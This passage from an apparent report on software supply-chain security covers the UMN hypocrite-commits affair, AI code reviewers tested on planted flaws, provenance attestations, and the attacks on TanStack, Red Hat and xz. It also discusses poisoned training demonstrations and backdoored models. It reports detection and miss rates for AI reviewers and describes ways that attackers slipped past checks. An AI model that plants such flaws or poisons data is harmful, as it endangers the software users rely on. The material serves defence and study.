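The developers may also have rejected the patches for reasons other than the bugs. A maintainer who turns down a patch as pointless keeps out anything hidden in it, so being selective helps defend against strangers who offer small fixes. It helps much less against someone whose work is wanted, as Tan's was at xz. The committee concluded that the experiments did not support the paper's main claims and that the paper's description of the experiments was sometimes misleading. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

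### Whether the experiment was ethical

Four researchers complained to the conference after Lu announced the paper on Twitter. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the study had experimented on open-source developers. The university's ethics board considered the study only after the experiment was over. It decided that the work was not research on human subjects, but the program committee later found that the board hadn't received enough detail about the experiment.

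The committee could not agree on whether the study counted as human-subjects research, but it agreed that the researchers had deceived people without consent, had not properly debriefed them, and had risked putting bugs into critical software. It thought they could have learned as much or more from a controlled experiment on a simulated project.

In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), some readers thought this reaction was exaggerated. One compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their own staff, who don't consent individually. Another replied that somebody senior at the company has approved those emails. Researchers could likewise run such a test fairly by getting permission from a project's leaders, who would make sure nobody merged a bad patch but wouldn't tell the reviewers about the test. The leaders' permission would not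 fully replace the reviewers' consent, and the reviewers would still lose some time, but far less than they lost here.

People in a simulated project who know they are in a security experiment will look for security problems, whereas maintainers doing routine reviews mostly want to know whether a patch works. The committee didn't discuss this drawback, which probably causes most evidence on planted flaws to overstate how well people detect them.

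### What lost trust cost the kernel

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of the university sent a bad patch based on the output of an experimental analysis tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, assumed it was part of the same study. LWN quoted his reply: "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches." He banned the whole university from contributing and prepared to remove 190 of its earlier patches. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, a group of kernel developers, soon concluded that the recent patches had been sent in good faith. The contributors had been careless, but because of the earlier deception, the developers could no longer tell whether a bad patch was deliberate.

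Linux maintainers therefore had to check all of the University of Minnesota's (UMN) commits. More than 80 developers were called on to help (TechRadar, *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*), and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published results for 435 commits (Tom's Hardware, *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*).

| Result of the second review | Commits |
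|---|---|
| correct | 349 |
| incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| no longer relevant | 12 |
| older than the research group | 9 |
| removed at the author's request | 1 |

These figures are better evidence about kernel review than the original experiment. If the 25 commits that needed later fixes were also wrong, 64 of the 435, or about 15%, contained a mistake when the developers accepted them. The sample isn't typical, because many of the patches dealt with obscure problems that few people can check with confidence. Most of the mistakes were probably not security flaws either. Still, the reviewers missed them even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

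The Linux Technical Advisory Board told the University of Minnesota to find an experienced developer to check its patches before they reached the kernel. In *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university's computer science department apologised again and called the study "inappropriately designed". The ban served mainly to show anger and press the university to act. It could not have kept out the original patches, because they came from Gmail accounts with invented names.

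The affair also started an argument about whether planted flaws need special attention. In the comments on LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader called PengZheng wrote that deliberate flaws could be much harder to find. Later that day, the kernel developer Al Viro asked why malicious intent would give a patch any recognisable features. If it doesn't, projects should review everything more carefully, and they will catch planted flaws along with mistakes.

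Both are right. Reviewers can't look for malice in the code, so Viro's remedy is the only one available to them. But an honest programmer makes mistakes at random, and tests or readers will notice many of them, while someone planting a flaw can choose one that is hard to notice. A project therefore probably catches a larger share of ordinary bugs than of planted ones.

### How much code anyone reviews

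Many changes to open-source packages are never reviewed, so review can't detect malicious code in them. In *Are Your Dependencies Code Reviewed?* (2022), Nasif Imtiaz and Laurie Williams studied the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, including PyPI and npm. They checked whether a second person had reviewed the changes in each package's ten latest updates. Only 9% of the packages had every update fully reviewed. Many of these packages have just one maintainer despite their popularity, so the share is probably lower among less popular packages.

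That study predates coding agents, which have increased the amount of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

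The share of pull requests on which human reviewers wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with a comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one quadrupled from 61 to about 245.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which suggests that ordinary quality did not collapse. But developers reverse a change when they notice something wrong with it, so the finding isn't evidence about planted flaws. The study also covers a single company with generous budgets for AI. An open-source project can't order its volunteers to review more, but it can refuse changes more easily than a company under pressure to double its output.

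Reviewers with too much to read have to choose what to check, and they may check less when they trust the author. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with written briefs instead of code. When reviewers were correctly told that the author made errors 30% of the time, all 40 reviews included at least one check against the source. When they were told 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included none, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers corrected the error every time they looked up the relevant line, so the failures came from not checking it.

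LangChain's "trusted-contributor" label could plausibly have the same effect on its reviewers, though code is different from a brief. A contributor's public record may also not be genuine. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 critical projects on GitHub and found that people could abuse the way contributions work in 85.9% of them. A project could use such labels to decide which proposals to review first, but hide the labels from the reviewers.

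### AI reviewers

AI reviewers don't get tired, can read every change, and find real flaws that people have missed. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) reports the results of running a system called PRGuard on past pull requests from open-source projects. This led to the discovery of 12 previously undisclosed flaws in five projects, each confirmed with a working demonstration. A demonstration proves that a flaw is real, but it doesn't show whether the contributor meant to create it.

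*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of code review on planted flaws. It used 14 open-source libraries written in C or C++, including curl and xz. One AI agent hid a flaw in ordinary maintenance work and wrote a program that used the flaw to cause a crash. A second agent reviewed the work without seeing that program, and could change the code. The researchers then reran the program on the reviewed code. The attack counted as failed if the crash no longer happened, but the reviewer got no credit for simply undoing the whole change.

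| AI reviewer | Share of 1,088 planted flaws caught |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 91% |

These rates are high, given that most projects would otherwise have one overworked volunteer review the code, or nobody. But they are averages, and Sonnet 5 missed 2% of the flaws in the easiest of three test settings and 24% in the hardest. The reviewers were also told to look for memory errors, the general kind of flaw the attackers were planting, whereas a real reviewer doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for or whether there is one.

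*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found lower detection rates in one comparison, where AI reviewers that read changes one at a time detected 50–60% of planted flaws. The two studies used different projects, flaws and definitions of success, so the real rate for a given project could be close to either figure or to neither. *Counting the Bandages* cites research suggesting that tests with planted errors can overstate detection, which is a reason to favour the lower figure.

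Unusually, in 79 of the 100 attacks that survived GPT-6-Sol's review in the Yang experiment, the model had rejected the change but then repaired the wrong part of the code. A project that refused every change GPT-6-Sol rejected would have blocked those 79 and let in about 2% of the planted flaws. In most of those 79 cases, though, GPT-6-Sol's report never mentioned the planted code, so the model had rejected the change for the wrong reason, as the kernel developers may have done with the hypocrite commits.

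*From Verdict to Diagnosis* criticises many other tests for giving credit when a reviewer rejects a bad change, without checking whether the reviewer found the actual flaw. A reviewer that rejects changes for mistaken reasons will keep out some attacks, but it will also turn away honest contributors, and the maintainer won't know which rejections to trust.

### False alarms

A detection rate is only useful alongside a false-alarm rate. The 85–91% detection rate was measured on changes that all contained a planted flaw, but nearly all the changes a real project receives are harmless. Suppose a project gets 10,000 changes a year, one of them malicious, and its AI reviewer catches 90% of planted flaws but also flags 5% of harmless changes. Its maintainers would get about 500 warnings, at most one of them about the attack, and would probably stop reading the warnings before reaching that one.

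Automated testing can be much better at detecting some flaws. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that works without an AI reviewer. Lily feeds a program generated inputs for ten minutes and monitors the program's requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm if the new version does something unusual that the previous version did not do with the same input. The tests used 13 commits and 50 releases that contained backdoors, along with harmless ones for comparison.

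| What Lily checked | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| commits | 90% | 0.2% |
| releases | 83% | 4.3% |

At these rates, the project with 10,000 changes would get about 20 false alarms a year. A Linux distribution that took in 10,000 releases would get about 430, or more than one a day. That is still manageable, because Lily narrows each alarm to fewer than a dozen lines for a person to read. Kokkonis and colleagues think Lily would have stopped three real attacks, including one in 2021 on the programming language PHP. The sample of backdoored commits is small. Lily looks for backdoors, so it doesn't replace checks for flaws like Heartbleed. It also compares each version with the last, so it can't find a backdoor that was there before the project started using Lily.

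Maintainers already get many false alarms from people who use AI to look for flaws. By the time curl stopped paying for security reports, AI-generated submissions had pushed the confirmation rate below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). In March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports about widely used open-source software, because there were too many submissions to check.

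Asking more AI agents may not help. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some told to argue against the finding, agreed on a serious flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist. A single practical test refuted it. Projects could therefore reasonably refuse to read any report without a working demonstration. They would miss some true reports of flaws that are hard to demonstrate, but at curl's rate of valid reports, a maintainer has to read more than 20 to find a real one.

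### Two approvals, release files and certified modules

Better reviewers won't help if one person can bypass them. Three proposals address this. A project could require two people other than the author to approve every change. Someone could check the files in each release as well as the source code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that developers build only from a collection of modules that experts have already examined. These proposals cover different gaps in past cases.

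| Case | Two approvals of each change | Check of release files against source | Certified modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | possibly | no | possibly |
| libarchive change | possibly | no | possibly |
| colors | yes, if the owner could not publish alone | no | probably |
| xz | unlikely | yes | only if the experts checked the release files |
| LiteLLM | no | yes | probably |

Requiring two approvals would have created a second chance to find Heartbleed, which only one person reviewed. It would also take more of reviewers' time, and many projects could not meet the requirement at all. When Tan was working on xz, Collin was the only other maintainer, so no change by Tan could have had two independent approvals. The rule also works only if the two approving accounts belong to different people, and the accounts that pressed Collin to share control probably did not.

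It would be less work to require two approvals only for the most sensitive parts of a project, such as its build pipeline, its list of dependencies and any code that handles passwords. Most projects should probably start with this narrower rule, though it would not have covered the libarchive change, which affected how a program printed messages.

An AI reviewer could serve as one of the two reviewers, but its approval isn't fully independent of another AI reviewer's. If the three reviewers tested by Yang and colleagues had missed flaws independently, about two of the 1,088 planted flaws would have got past all three. In fact 28 did, because a flaw that is hard for one model to detect tends to be hard for the others. A reviewer from a second company still caught about two-thirds of what a Claude reviewer missed. Adding one to Sonnet 5 would cost little and leave about 5% of the planted flaws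 undetected instead of 14%.

Someone other than the code's author has to run the AI reviewer. The owner of a package like colors can switch off any check in his own project or publish despite it, so the review of these packages has to happen at the registry or at the companies that use the code.

Registries and Linux distributions are well placed to check release files against their source because they can do so without the maintainer's cooperation. This check would have exposed the extra material in xz's release archives and the LiteLLM versions that had no matching source code, but it would miss a flaw that is openly in the source. Releases also often differ from their source for innocent reasons. Imtiaz and Williams found that about one update in five contained at least one file they could not trace to the project's public code, mostly files generated by tools or included by accident.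 A rule against all such files would block about a fifth of updates, so projects would first have to change how they make releases, or someone would have to inspect the exceptions.

Certifying modules would be the most far-reaching measure. Under the proposal, experts would review each module for security, record where it came from and describe exactly how other software may use it. AI agents that write software would have to choose from this collection instead of installing whatever they find. Microsoft already runs something similar for the modules that customers use to set up its cloud services. The strictest form of certification is a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires. Researchers have produced such a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, but according to the proposal, this costs too much for most software.

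With certification, a malicious update would no longer reach users as soon as its author published it, whether the author was an insider or someone using stolen credentials. The experts would still miss some flaws, for the same reasons other reviewers do. They would also become insiders with power over everyone who relied on the collection. The attack on LiteLLM through its security scanner shows how useful such a position can be to an attacker. Every update, including urgent security fixes, would have to wait for the experts' approval.

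The cost depends mostly on how many packages need certifying. Suppose each package has six releases a year and an expert needs one working day to certify each release. Certifying all 11,508 packages in the reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus assembled would take more than 300 people working full time. The ten packages behind the travel-booking agent would take 60 working days a year, which a company could afford, especially if it shared the work with other companies that use the same packages.

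## What provenance records prove

Even if experts certify all ten packages behind the travel-booking agent, the company still has to make sure that its server installs the files the experts examined. A provenance attestation can help. It is a signed statement of where a file came from, which source code went into it and which process built it. npm and PyPI both publish attestations alongside packages, but in 2026 attackers repeatedly published malware with valid attestations.

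### From a commit to an installed file

Suppose LangChain publishes the volunteer's fix to langchain-core with an attestation. The record takes shape in six steps:

1. GitHub's machines build the release file and calculate its hash, the same kind of checksum that a lockfile can record.
2. The attestation links this hash to the source by naming the repository and the exact commit the build started from.
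3. It also names the build process, meaning the workflow and the service that ran it.
4. The workflow signs the attestation through Sigstore, a free public signing service. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived identity token, which Sigstore accepts as proof of which workflow is asking. A temporary key signs the statement, and the workflow then discards the key, so a thief can't steal it later.
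5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can quietly remove an entry.
6. The travel company's server downloads the file, calculates the hash again, checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the repository with the one the company expected.

Users can easily skip verifying the attestation, because an installer normally compares the file's hash with the one the registry lists, but the attestation usually needs a separate check. They also have to specify which repository they expect the package to come from, because anyone can get a valid attestation for a package built from their own code. Looking at the registry's web page isn't enough. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, reports that Endor Labs, a security company, found 42 malicious packages displaying forged Sigstore badges on npm.

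If everything matches and the build was secure, the company knows that this exact file came from that commit through that workflow. It doesn't know whether the commit is harmless, whether anyone reviewed it or whether its author is honest. If a maintainer commits a backdoor and the normal workflow builds it, the attestation will still be valid and accurate.

### Whether TanStack's malware had valid attestations

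Whether the build was secure matters a great deal. The main standard for judging this is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which sets three levels for builds.

| Build level | Requirement | Who could still get a false record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a record of how the file was made | almost anyone involved in the build |
| 2 | a hosted service runs the build and signs the record | someone who gets their own code into the build |
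| 3 | the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | someone who controls the service |

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites. This took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware was a worm that spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

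The malicious packages carried valid attestations, and nothing distinguished these from the attestations on genuine TanStack releases, according to SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard. SLSA also found that npm's built-in attestations reach only level 2, not the level 3 that several reports and a later SANS summary attributed to the packages.

An outsider exploited a badly configured workflow to get code into TanStack's release process. That code took the workflow's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, main branch and release workflow, so a company that checked all three would have accepted the malware. The workflow had run, but building TanStack's source code would not have produced those files. A valid level 2 attestation therefore shows that something running inside the named workflow generated it,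 but not that the file was built from the named source code.

The SLSA project says that a level 3 service would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the claim follows from the written requirements, which forbid one build from tampering with stored files that another build reuses. The project also admits that an attacker who gets code into a trusted build by another route could still obtain a record that meets the standard.

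A simpler check, an alert for any package published during a failed run, might also have exposed the attack within minutes. Both runs that published the malware failed because TanStack's tests found a problem.

### More malware with valid records

On 1 June, someone using a Red Hat maintainer's account published more than 30 of the company's npm packages with a worm that stole credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that Red Hat had protected its main branch, the official line of the code, and that this protection held. The attacker published from temporary branches that nobody had reviewed. npm accepted the packages because trusted publishing checks the repository and the name of the workflow file, but checks the branch only if the maintainer turns on an optional setting.

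The attestations named the temporary branches accurately. One branch existed for about a second, which should have looked very odd to anyone who read the record, but the usual check is only whether a package came from the right repository. BoostSecurity published its analysis while the attack was still under investigation. It inferred Red Hat's settings from what the attacker managed to do, and had not confirmed how the attacker got into the account.

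In July, Microsoft found valid signatures on malicious AsyncAPI packages built from commits that the project had not authorised. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid attestations. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports a further case in September.

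The cryptography worked in each of these cases. Attackers had learned to publish through the systems that produce valid records, instead of uploading files from outside. BoostSecurity quotes the researcher Adnan Khan's complaint that trusted publishing turns GitHub credentials into the new npm token, meaning that thieves now steal GitHub credentials rather than npm tokens.

### What trusted publishing leaves open

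GitHub lists npm, PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates among the registries that support trusted publishing. Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived publishing key like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM, but it doesn't automatically block every other way to publish. At launch, GitHub announced in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) that npm would accept packages only from the authorised workflow, but npm's current documentation describes trusted publishing as an addition to keys and manual publishing. A maintainer has to forbid the old keys separately, and even then a person who passes two-factor authentication can still publish by hand.

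npm's strictest option is staged publishing, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat attack, but complained in June that few maintainers would turn it on. npm has since changed the default. A trusted publisher set up after 3 September 2026 can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing. Older ones carry on as before. The approval can come from the same maintainer who prepared the release, so staging is a good defence against a thief and a poor one against Jia Tan.

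A missing attestation can have an innocent explanation. npm doesn't generate attestations for code in private repositories or for releases made through CircleCI, a popular build service, and maintainers can switch them off. A release without an attestation is more suspicious if all the package's earlier releases had one.

### The npm flaw of October 2026

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security revealed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. When a maintainer chose which GitHub repository could publish a package, npm stored the repository's name rather than the permanent number GitHub gives every repository. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become available, and whoever registered that name could publish new versions of the package without stealing any credentials.

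This worked only if the maintainer had never published the package from that repository, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Bloom still found more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they were downloaded over a million times a month, an average of several hundred each, so most were minor. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package and repositories.

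Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that a release published this way would also have carried a valid attestation. The attestation would have named the attacker's repository, but that repository would have had the maintainer's former name, so a user who compared only names might have noticed nothing.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six more messages. On 2 October GitHub announced a fix. A new trusted publisher now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first release binds it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't make clear in its statement whether it also bound older configurations. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw in the nearly four months between the report and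 the fix.

AI agents make such flaws harder to notice because they install many packages that no person looks at. Bloom, a security vendor, estimates from its own customers' data that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. According to *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026), Bloom also said it had blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. That package was vulnerable to takeover but did not necessarily contain malware. No developer will read the attestations for 350 installations a month, so software has to check them.

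### Lists of ingredients and second builds

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions and usually their suppliers. It is most useful after an attack. When news of the xz backdoor broke, a company with a complete list for every server could search for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in minutes. Before then, the list would have shown xz 5.6.0 as an ordinary component, and a signature on the list would only have proved who wrote the list. Bills of materials also tend to leave out build tools, such as Trivy, the compromised scanner that LiteLLM used.

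Comparing the bills of materials for two releases can reveal an attack sooner. Mastra's malicious releases all added the same new dependency, an imitation of a date library. A program that flagged new dependencies would have caught it, but it would also flag many harmless ones, and someone would have to check each.

Reproducible builds offer a much stronger check than attestations because they don't require anyone to trust the project's own build pipeline. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source and follows the same steps gets exactly the same file. An independent party can rebuild a release and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, either the release contains something that isn't in the source or the build went wrong. A rebuild of TanStack's packages on a separate machine would have been clean, so it would have differed from the malicious versions.

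Many builds aren't reproducible, often because their files include the time of the build or details of the machine that produced them. In July 2025 Google announced OSS Rebuild, a project that rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and Crates and ignores harmless differences like these. Rebuilding also can't detect a flaw in the source, because the rebuilt package will contain it too. AsyncAPI's malicious packages would have passed this check, since the attacker had changed the source before the workflow ran.

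### Which checks would have stopped xz

Within weeks of Freund's discovery, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University Linz examined each stage of the xz attack and considered what might have interrupted it. They call their analysis, *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), preliminary, and they did not test the measures they considered.

Better proof of who made a change would have achieved little at xz. Google's automated bug-finding service labelled one of Tan's requests "ready to merge" because it correctly identified Tan's account as an xz maintainer's. Lins and colleagues suggest recording every release in a public log, so that the rightful owner can spot one they didn't make. That would have alerted Mastra's maintainers, but at xz the attacker was one of the rightful owners. Lins and colleagues also consider requiring a government-backed digital identity,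 such as the EU's, before a contributor becomes a maintainer. They warn that criminals could bribe or blackmail the holder of a real identity, and that the requirement could endanger people who work on privacy software.

Reproducible builds would also have missed the backdoor if the builders had started from Tan's release archive. Everyone would have built the same backdoored library, and the matching hashes would have given false reassurance. The comparison has to start from the public repository, which was not Debian's usual practice in 2024. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 packages that popular server programs on Debian depend on. About 42 used archives that a project had made separately, as xz did, and only 10 used the archive that the code-hosting site generates automatically from the repository. They could not trace the source of the other 9.

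Lins and colleagues recommend that projects create release archives in an automated pipeline with public instructions, or that distributions build directly from the repository. Either change would have blocked the method Tan used, but Tan might still have succeeded by putting the part of the backdoor that was missing from the repository there and hoping that nobody would read it. That would have been riskier, since anyone following the project's changes would have seen it. It is hard to say how much riskier, because hardly anyone was following xz.

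One of their proposals is to run a library in a separate process with few permissions, as web browsers do with risky code. This doesn't depend on detecting anything. A compression library confined in this way could not have tampered with the login service. Confinement slows the program somewhat and takes a good deal of programming work. The same approach would suit the travel agent, whose packages share one process.

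### Four attacks compared

The table shows what each measure would have done if the project had adopted it before its attack and its users had enforced it. "Prevented" means the attacker could not have published the release that way. "Exposed" means the release would have failed a check, and "missed" means it would have passed.

| Attack | Attestation | Trusted publishing as the only route | Bill of materials | Rebuild from the repository |
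|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz | exposed | missed; Tan did not publish through a registry | missed | exposed |
| LiteLLM | exposed | probably prevented | missed | exposed |
| Mastra | exposed | prevented, if nobody could publish by hand | exposed, if users reviewed new dependencies | exposed |
| agent-framework | probably exposed | unclear, because the attacker's route is unknown | missed | exposed |

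Attestations and rebuilds perform very well here because all four attackers released files that didn't match the public source. For agent-framework, this depends on Read's inference about how the attacker published it.

The table overstates the protection these measures offer, though, because it assumes that the attackers would have done the same thing regardless. The TanStack and Red Hat attackers got around trusted publishing. The second malicious version of agent-framework also tried to obtain identity tokens from GitHub workflows, so build servers are still targets even when short-lived tokens replace stored passwords.

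An insider could adapt even more easily, because someone who can merge code can let the normal workflow build, sign and publish a planted flaw. All four columns would then be marked "missed", except for any new dependency. The security specialist Jeff Williams told ReversingLabs that trusted publishing was the biggest win among npm's recent changes, but that they still can't deal with malicious insiders or compromised maintainers.

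### The case for keeping the records

Williams is right that these records don't stop a determined insider, but they leave attackers with fewer options. Before trusted publishing, an attacker with one stolen key could publish a package from anywhere. Now an attacker often has to take over a workflow or a GitHub account, which takes more work and leaves more traces. Attestations also make it hard to pass off a fake package as the genuine one, because an impostor can't get a record that names the real repository, at least when the registry checks repositories properly.

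A missing provenance record can be a sign of compromise. According to GitHub, researchers investigate packages that suddenly stop using trusted publishing, because this may mean that someone has stolen a key. AutoDoc Security Notes, a personal blog, points out that the malicious versions of axios had no attestation, whereas genuine releases came through a verified pipeline. An installer that refused any release with less provenance than the last one would have blocked the malicious versions.

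Good records also make investigations faster. LiteLLM had to compare many earlier releases with their source to find which were clean. An attestation immediately gives the commit and workflow for each release. npm deleted the malicious Red Hat packages and the attacker deleted the temporary branches, but Sigstore's log, which the attacker could not erase, still shows which branch and commit produced each package.

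The log keeps account names too. Jia Tan's name was probably invented, so a permanent record of it would not have led investigators to a person, but every project that had accepted work from the account could have used the record to find what to examine again. An employee or well-known maintainer who works under a real name has more to lose and may be deterred, because colleagues can trace a flaw years later to the person who merged it. SLSA's newest version also covers the source code, including which accounts were involved in a change and whether the project's review rules were in force. It can show that two accounts approved a change, but one person could control both.

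Valid provenance can create false confidence. BoostSecurity compares it to the padlock in a web browser, which showed that a connection was encrypted but which many people took to mean that the site was honest. Attestations would make the travel company less safe if it installed packages immediately because they were signed. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) shows that developers disagree about whether to prioritise delays or signing. The two work against different attacks, so there's little reason to choose between them. A one-day wait would probably have kept out TanStack's malware despite its valid attestations, whereas catching the xz backdoor called for comparing the released package with the repository.

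### Models and training data

The same kinds of record exist for AI models and their data, but they prove less and fewer developers use them.

| Record | What it can show | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| signed model file | who published the weights, and that nobody has changed them since | tools available; some publishers sign |
| bill of materials for a model or dataset | which components and data the developer declares | standard formats available; mostly voluntary |
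| record of data origin | where the training data came from | detailed for a few fully open models; rare for frontier models |
| proof of training | which data produced the weights | research |

Signing a model works much like signing a package. A program calculates a hash for each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed the models in its catalogue since March of that year. Hugging Face does not require publishers to sign their models, so someone who downloads a model there can often identify the publisher only by the account name.

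A signature would stop a thief from swapping a model's weights for altered ones, but it wouldn't protect against the publisher of a poisoned model, as in the *Malice in Agentland* experiments, who could truthfully sign it as their own work. Rebuilding, the strongest check for software, doesn't work for models because training a model twice gives different weights. If the travel company rents its model over the internet, it never receives a file whose hash it could check.

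The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, have had fields for models and datasets since 2023 and 2024 respectively. A model's bill can list the base model, the fine-tuning datasets and the licences that apply. This would help a company find every agent built on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned. But the developer fills in the bill, and nobody can confirm the entries by inspecting the model's weights. A software package's bill is much easier to verify because the components are in the package file.

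Records of where training data came from have often been incomplete. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. A licence is one of the simplest things to record, so details such as who wrote each example are unlikely to be more complete. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models along with the weights, so outsiders can search it for suspicious text. But developers of frontier models treat their data as a trade secret and usually disclose it only in outline.

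Dataset owners can also publish a hash of every item. This helps when a dataset is a list of web addresses, because the developer can use the hashes to detect pages that an attacker has altered since they were listed. Harmless edits, such as resizing an image, also change the hash, so a developer who rejects every mismatch would lose some good data.

The most ambitious idea is to prove what a model was trained on. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a method in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and commits to those copies and the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training for some randomly chosen intervals and checks that each result is close to the copy saved at the end of that interval. The match can't be exact because different machines give slightly different numbers.

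Repeating a sample of training intervals could catch a developer who had lied about much of the training data, but it is much less suited to finding a few poisoned examples. If a developer divided training into 10,000 intervals and hid undeclared data in one of them, a verifier who repeated 100 would have a 1% chance of choosing it. The verifier also needs to see the data, which frontier developers don't want to show anyone. Cryptographers have worked on proofs that would keep the data secret, but these take so much computing power that they have been practical only for models far smaller than those behind today's agents.

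Even a perfect proof would only produce an accurate list of the training data. If an annotator's 100 poisoned demonstrations were on the list, the proof would confirm that the model had learned from them, but somebody would still have to recognise them as poisoned. Once a company had found one bad demonstration, it could use the list to look up everything else the same annotator had contributed, and retrain without it. If the travel company trains its own agent, it can get this benefit with little effort by keeping a hash of each demonstration file and the name of the person who recorded it.

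## Who is responsible for checking the components of frontier AI

The travel company can keep track of its agent's demonstrations because it recorded them itself, but it did not write the ten packages the agent runs on. Several other groups could check those packages, so each can hope that another is doing it.

### Six candidates

Maintainers know their code best and can often tell quickly whether a change makes sense. But many of them are unpaid, they usually publish under licences that include no guarantee of safety, and a maintainer's checks give no protection if that maintainer is the attacker.

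Every release passes through a registry, so one check by PyPI or npm could protect everyone who installs a package. A registry can run scanners on thousands of releases a day, but its staff can't read them all. PyPI belongs to a non-profit foundation with few staff. npm has less excuse because it belongs to GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

The makers of agent frameworks choose packages for all their users. They could avoid a package with a single maintainer, or keep their own reviewed copy of it. But a framework usually accepts a range of versions of each package, so a malicious release can reach users without the framework's makers doing anything.

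Frontier developers have money, security staff and models that are good at reading code, so it is fair to expect them to check what goes into their own models, apps and frameworks. But a developer that only sells access to a model cannot control which packages its customers install alongside it.

Only the company that deploys an agent knows what the agent is for and which accounts it can use. The travel company can limit its agent's payment card, and nobody upstream can do that for it. But a small business is very unlikely to find a backdoor that xz's other maintainer missed.

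Governments can make all competitors pay for checking, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. But their intelligence agencies might prefer to use an unrepaired flaw rather than have it fixed. In 2023, dozens of security experts raised this objection to a draft of the EU's rules on reporting flaws.

### OpenAI and axios

The most useful evidence about how a frontier developer handles outside code comes from two statements OpenAI published after attacks reached it. The first attack came through axios, a JavaScript package for sending requests to websites. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* says axios is downloaded over 100 million times a week. In late March 2026, attackers hijacked a lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions of the package. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft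 both blame a North Korean group.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that one of the company's automated workflows downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios on 31 March. The workflow had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Anyone who stole that certificate could have made a fake Codex look genuine.

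OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate, because of when each step of the job ran. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

OpenAI blamed the settings of its own workflow, which identified a component by a floating tag instead of an exact commit. A floating tag is a label that the component's owner can move to a different version. The workflow also had no minimum age for new packages.

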